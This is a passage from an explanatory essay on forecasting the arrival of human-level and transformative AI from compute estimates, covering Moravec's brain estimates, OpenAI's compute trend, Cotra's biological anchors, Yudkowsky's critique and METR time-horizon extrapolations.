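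10⁶ × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different result could have been explained just as easily. The check also depends on Deep Blue's software. Experiments by hippke indicate that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 desktop computer.

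For the date, Moravec assumed that human-like machines would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000. AI programs typically had 500 MIPS available in 1998, so reaching 100 million would take

log₂(10⁸ / 500) ≈ 17.6 doublings

Computer capacity doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Extrapolating these rates puts human-level computers in 2033, 2024 and 2016 respectively. Moravec predicted that computers would reach human level in the 2020s, and that home computers would do so before 2030.

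Moravec was about right about raw speed. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ low-precision FLOP/s, though it cost far more than $1,000. Gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 now reach similar speeds for one or two thousand dollars. However, a low-precision FLOP is a smaller unit of work than some of the instructions Moravec was counting. Memory is still far short of his estimate for the brain, which was 100 million megabytes (100 terabytes), about 4,000 times as much as an RTX 4090 has.

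Moravec was further off about spending. He doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million supercomputer to developing one artificial human when real ones were plentiful. AI developers now spend more than that on a single training run. He foresaw that large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would train programs that could then be copied onto many cheaper machines. But his predicted date applies only to the computer that runs the finished program.

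His history of the field shows why budgets matter. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but the computing power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because research groups moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing about $10,000. He blamed this for much of AI's slow progress.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his estimates had changed:

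| When | Computing needed (operations per second) | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, in about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer, by 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer, by about 2030 |

The early dates depended on funding that never arrived. Moravec's essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) still described human equivalence as possible "perhaps by the next decade". Between the last two rows, he raised his estimate of the required computing power tenfold, by scaling from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, and cut the assumed price of the machine to a tenth. The date barely moved because new data showed computing prices falling faster.

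### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

Twenty years later OpenAI measured the compute that developers were actually using. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is a factor of

2^(12/3.4) ≈ 11.5 a year

In its 2018 analysis "AI and Compute", OpenAI found that the compute used to train the largest AI systems grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a 7-fold increase. OpenAI did not give a date for human-level AI, but it concluded that, as long as the trend continued, people should prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018.

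Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the trend would soon become unaffordable. At the recent rate of hardware progress, 1.49× a year, sustaining 11.5× annual growth in compute would require budgets to grow by 11.5 / 1.49 ≈ 7.7× a year. The cost of a single run would rise from $1 million to nearly $30 billion after five years.

The trend stopped holding almost immediately. Alex Lyzhov's post *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth later resumed at a slower pace. In a larger sample of systems from 2012 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.7 months.

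If the 3.4-month doubling trend had held from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute would have grown by a factor of about 170 million. It grew by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 3,000. OpenAI was right that compute would keep growing much faster than chips improved, but it measured that rate over a few years when developers were moving from small budgets to large ones.

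### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, combined compute requirements, prices and spending in one model. She used it in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, which she defined as AI that would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This is a different target from human-level AI and arguably a harder one.

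She first asked how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Her six answers each start from a biological quantity, or anchor. The simplest is the lifetime anchor, the computation a brain does while growing up. With 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and a billion seconds (about 32 years) to reach peak productivity, this is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra then multiplied this estimate by 1,000 because AI systems learn less efficiently than people, which gave this anchor a median of 10²⁷ FLOP. She calls the factor somewhat arbitrary. She estimated that GPT-3 had trained on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, OpenAI Five on 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on 10,000.

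She gave it little weight. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar with about 10²³ FLOP for around $1 million, and she reasoned that if a somewhat larger run could transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for one already.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about 32 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
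| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | 10% |

The three network anchors share a formula:

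training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, H is the horizon (how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether an action worked), and P is the number of parameters. K and α come from experiments on how much data networks need, so K × P^α is the number of training examples. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶. A commenter on her later work gives the model's median for training examples as 22 trillion. With a 30-second horizon, that makes

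10¹⁶ × 30 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP

close to her figure of about 10³¹ for short horizons. A horizon of one year would raise the total a millionfold. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and no chart of chip prices can reduce it.

Transformative AI becomes affordable in her model when

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ FLOP required in 2020

FLOP per dollar is the only term on the left that measures hardware. She assumed that it would double every 2.5 years and that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The resulting median was in the early 2050s. The forecast therefore relied on more than compute, although people often describe it as based on compute alone.

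### The 2022 revision and the error in the software term

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast about a decade earlier, to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The main reason was a change in what she thought the AI would have to do. She had pictured a system able to do nearly all remote work, especially science, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made progress ten times as fast, the ten years would shrink to one. AI research also seemed learnable from short tasks, which lowered H.

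One update moved the forecast later instead. DeepMind's Chinchilla result raised α from 0.8 to 1, meaning that a brain-sized network would need more data than she had assumed. A commenter objected that learning to train models more efficiently should bring the date closer. The result delays the date only if the network must be the size of a brain, and it also suggested that a smaller network trained on more data might do as well.

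Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's model with later data, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra's estimates of spending and price were close. The model assumed effective compute would grow 3.6× a year, but according to Epoch AI's data it grew 10.7× a year, with 3.6× from compute and 3.0× from algorithms. Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress (1.3× a year rather than 3.0×) accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra left out.

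Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6× a year would close it in 21.6 years, and growth of 10.7× a year would close it in 11.7. When Crox put the newer rates into a version of Tom Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra said that she spent the least time on her estimate of software progress. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise for it directly. Progress on frontier language models turned out to be faster than on AlexNet's image task, but the corrected rate is one of the most disputed numbers in the field. If software improves 3× a year, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020, which exceeds the lifetime anchor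 but falls well short of the short-horizon anchor. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, they are equivalent to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, which exceeds both.

Some forecasters still think a median between 2045 and 2050 is reasonable for transformative AI in Cotra's strict economic sense. When Alexander says her date is no longer plausible, he is referring to human-level AI.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the method was unsound. He said brains and computers work so differently that the amount of computing a brain uses is a poor guide to how much a computer needs. That depends on the algorithm, and studying the brain can't show when researchers will find the right one. Alexander compared this to aeroplanes, which people couldn't build in 1900 but could in 1920. Yudkowsky expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant,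 probably before the 2050s. His date was earlier than Cotra's, although his objection alone could also support a later one.

He also saw Moravec's forecast as a warning. As Alexander recounts the argument in *Biological Anchors*, Moravec went wrong by ignoring training, and a proper anchor for training would lie somewhere between the compute used in a human childhood and that used in evolution. Cotra's figures put that range at 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Even at 5× a year, compute would take 24 years to grow from the low end to the high end.

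Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make about how developers will build transformative AI and how directly the report's compute estimates translate into dates. Other defenders pointed out that anyone who expects faster software progress can enter a faster rate in the model. They also thought Yudkowsky was unfair to Moravec, whose forecast was roughly right about how much compute the AI boom would require.

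These replies support a modest use of the anchors. If the methods of 2020 would work at some affordable scale, the calculation gives a rough latest date for human-level AI, because a better method can only bring the date forward, but it can't give an earliest date. Entering a faster rate of software progress only partly answers Yudkowsky, because a smooth rate can't represent a discovery that makes something possible for the first time.

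Events so far have partly supported both sides. Alexander sees no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, and counts reasoning models as a smaller change. But expected dates have moved in Yudkowsky's direction because existing methods improved faster than Cotra assumed. The writer nostalgebraist probably came closest to identifying the actual fault, noting that Cotra's software forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers.

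### Time horizons and slower compute growth

By 2025 many forecasters no longer based their forecasts on comparisons with the brain. They instead extrapolated METR's time horizons, which directly measure how long a task AI systems can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that horizons double every 170 days and estimates that models will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years, after about 8.6 doublings. At that point AI research might speed up substantially. The analysis also expects growth in compute to start slowing towards the end of the four years, which a plain extrapolation ignores.

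Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built that dependence into a model. Horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also produces better algorithms. In simplified form, let g be the growth rate of the logarithm of compute, and suppose that algorithms improve at s × g. The logarithm of the time horizon then grows at

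k × (g + s × g) = k × (1 + s) × g

where k and s are constants. Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, and slower compute growth delays every milestone. Suppose compute had been growing 5× a year and slowed to 2×. The growth rate would fall to ln 2 / ln 5 = 43% of its old value, and Redwood Research's four years would become more than nine.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption about algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out runaway software improvement without more compute, but forecasters disagree about whether that could happen. Their evidence that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025 has the same weakness as the chess regressions, which also compared two steady trends.

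Time horizons also no longer appear to grow at a constant rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that growth may have sped up because developers were quickly raising RL compute to the level of pretraining compute. If so, the acceleration is a one-time gain that brings the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Companies publish too little about their RL compute for outsiders to test this explanation.

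Horizons are also hard to convert into usefulness. METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, since some are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. Task lengths are based on how long skilled professionals take, and the best engineers would be faster. Averaging those times differently would raise the estimated lengths by about 25%. Since May 2026, METR has called values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can yet check horizons from one day to one month.

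The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses horizons alongside other indicators. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems automating AI research, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares that scenario with events. The group graded both numerical predictions and descriptive ones, such as whether companies were advertising AI agents as personal assistants. One projection from the results puts full automation of coding in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030. Two of the group's forecasters disagreed despite having the same evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was 2029, and he expected the later stage to take about one year, while Eli Lifland's estimates were the early 2030s and about two years.

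Compute still matters in this approach, but it is one of several inputs. Breaking a forecast into yearly predictions lets people see early if it is wrong. Cotra's forecast of a date in the 2050s allowed few such checks, and others found the error in its software term only when they measured that term separately.

### The right decade, without the order of abilities

Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would match his estimate of the brain's computing power in the 2020s, and the decade did bring both the chips and an AI boom that depends on them. When computing per dollar grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate of the computing required changes the forecast date relatively little. A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years if computing per dollar doubles every year, and by 5.6 years at the recent doubling time of 1.7 years.

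Matching the brain's computing power did not produce a machine with a person's range of abilities. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, a billion seconds of thinking takes 10²³ operations, and training GPT-3 took about three times as many. GPT-3 could write fluent text but couldn't do most jobs. Cotra noted that, under her framework, the models of 2020 were only somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice. That comparison does not indicate that such a model would write English before a robot could fly or forage as well as a bee.

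Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would match human abilities. He pictured those abilities as a landscape slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. He based the order on evolution rather than on instruction counts, reasoning that people are best at what mattered longest for survival. The order has held up fairly well for hand-eye coordination but less well for social interaction, at least in writing, since language models could hold a conversation while robots still struggled to handle unfamiliar objects.

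Cotra listed work that short-horizon training might automate, including customer service, routine programming, research assistance and fiddly factory jobs such as tying knots. In her framework, similar training could produce all of these abilities, and a reader could not have predicted from the FLOP totals that programming would be automated before knot-tying.
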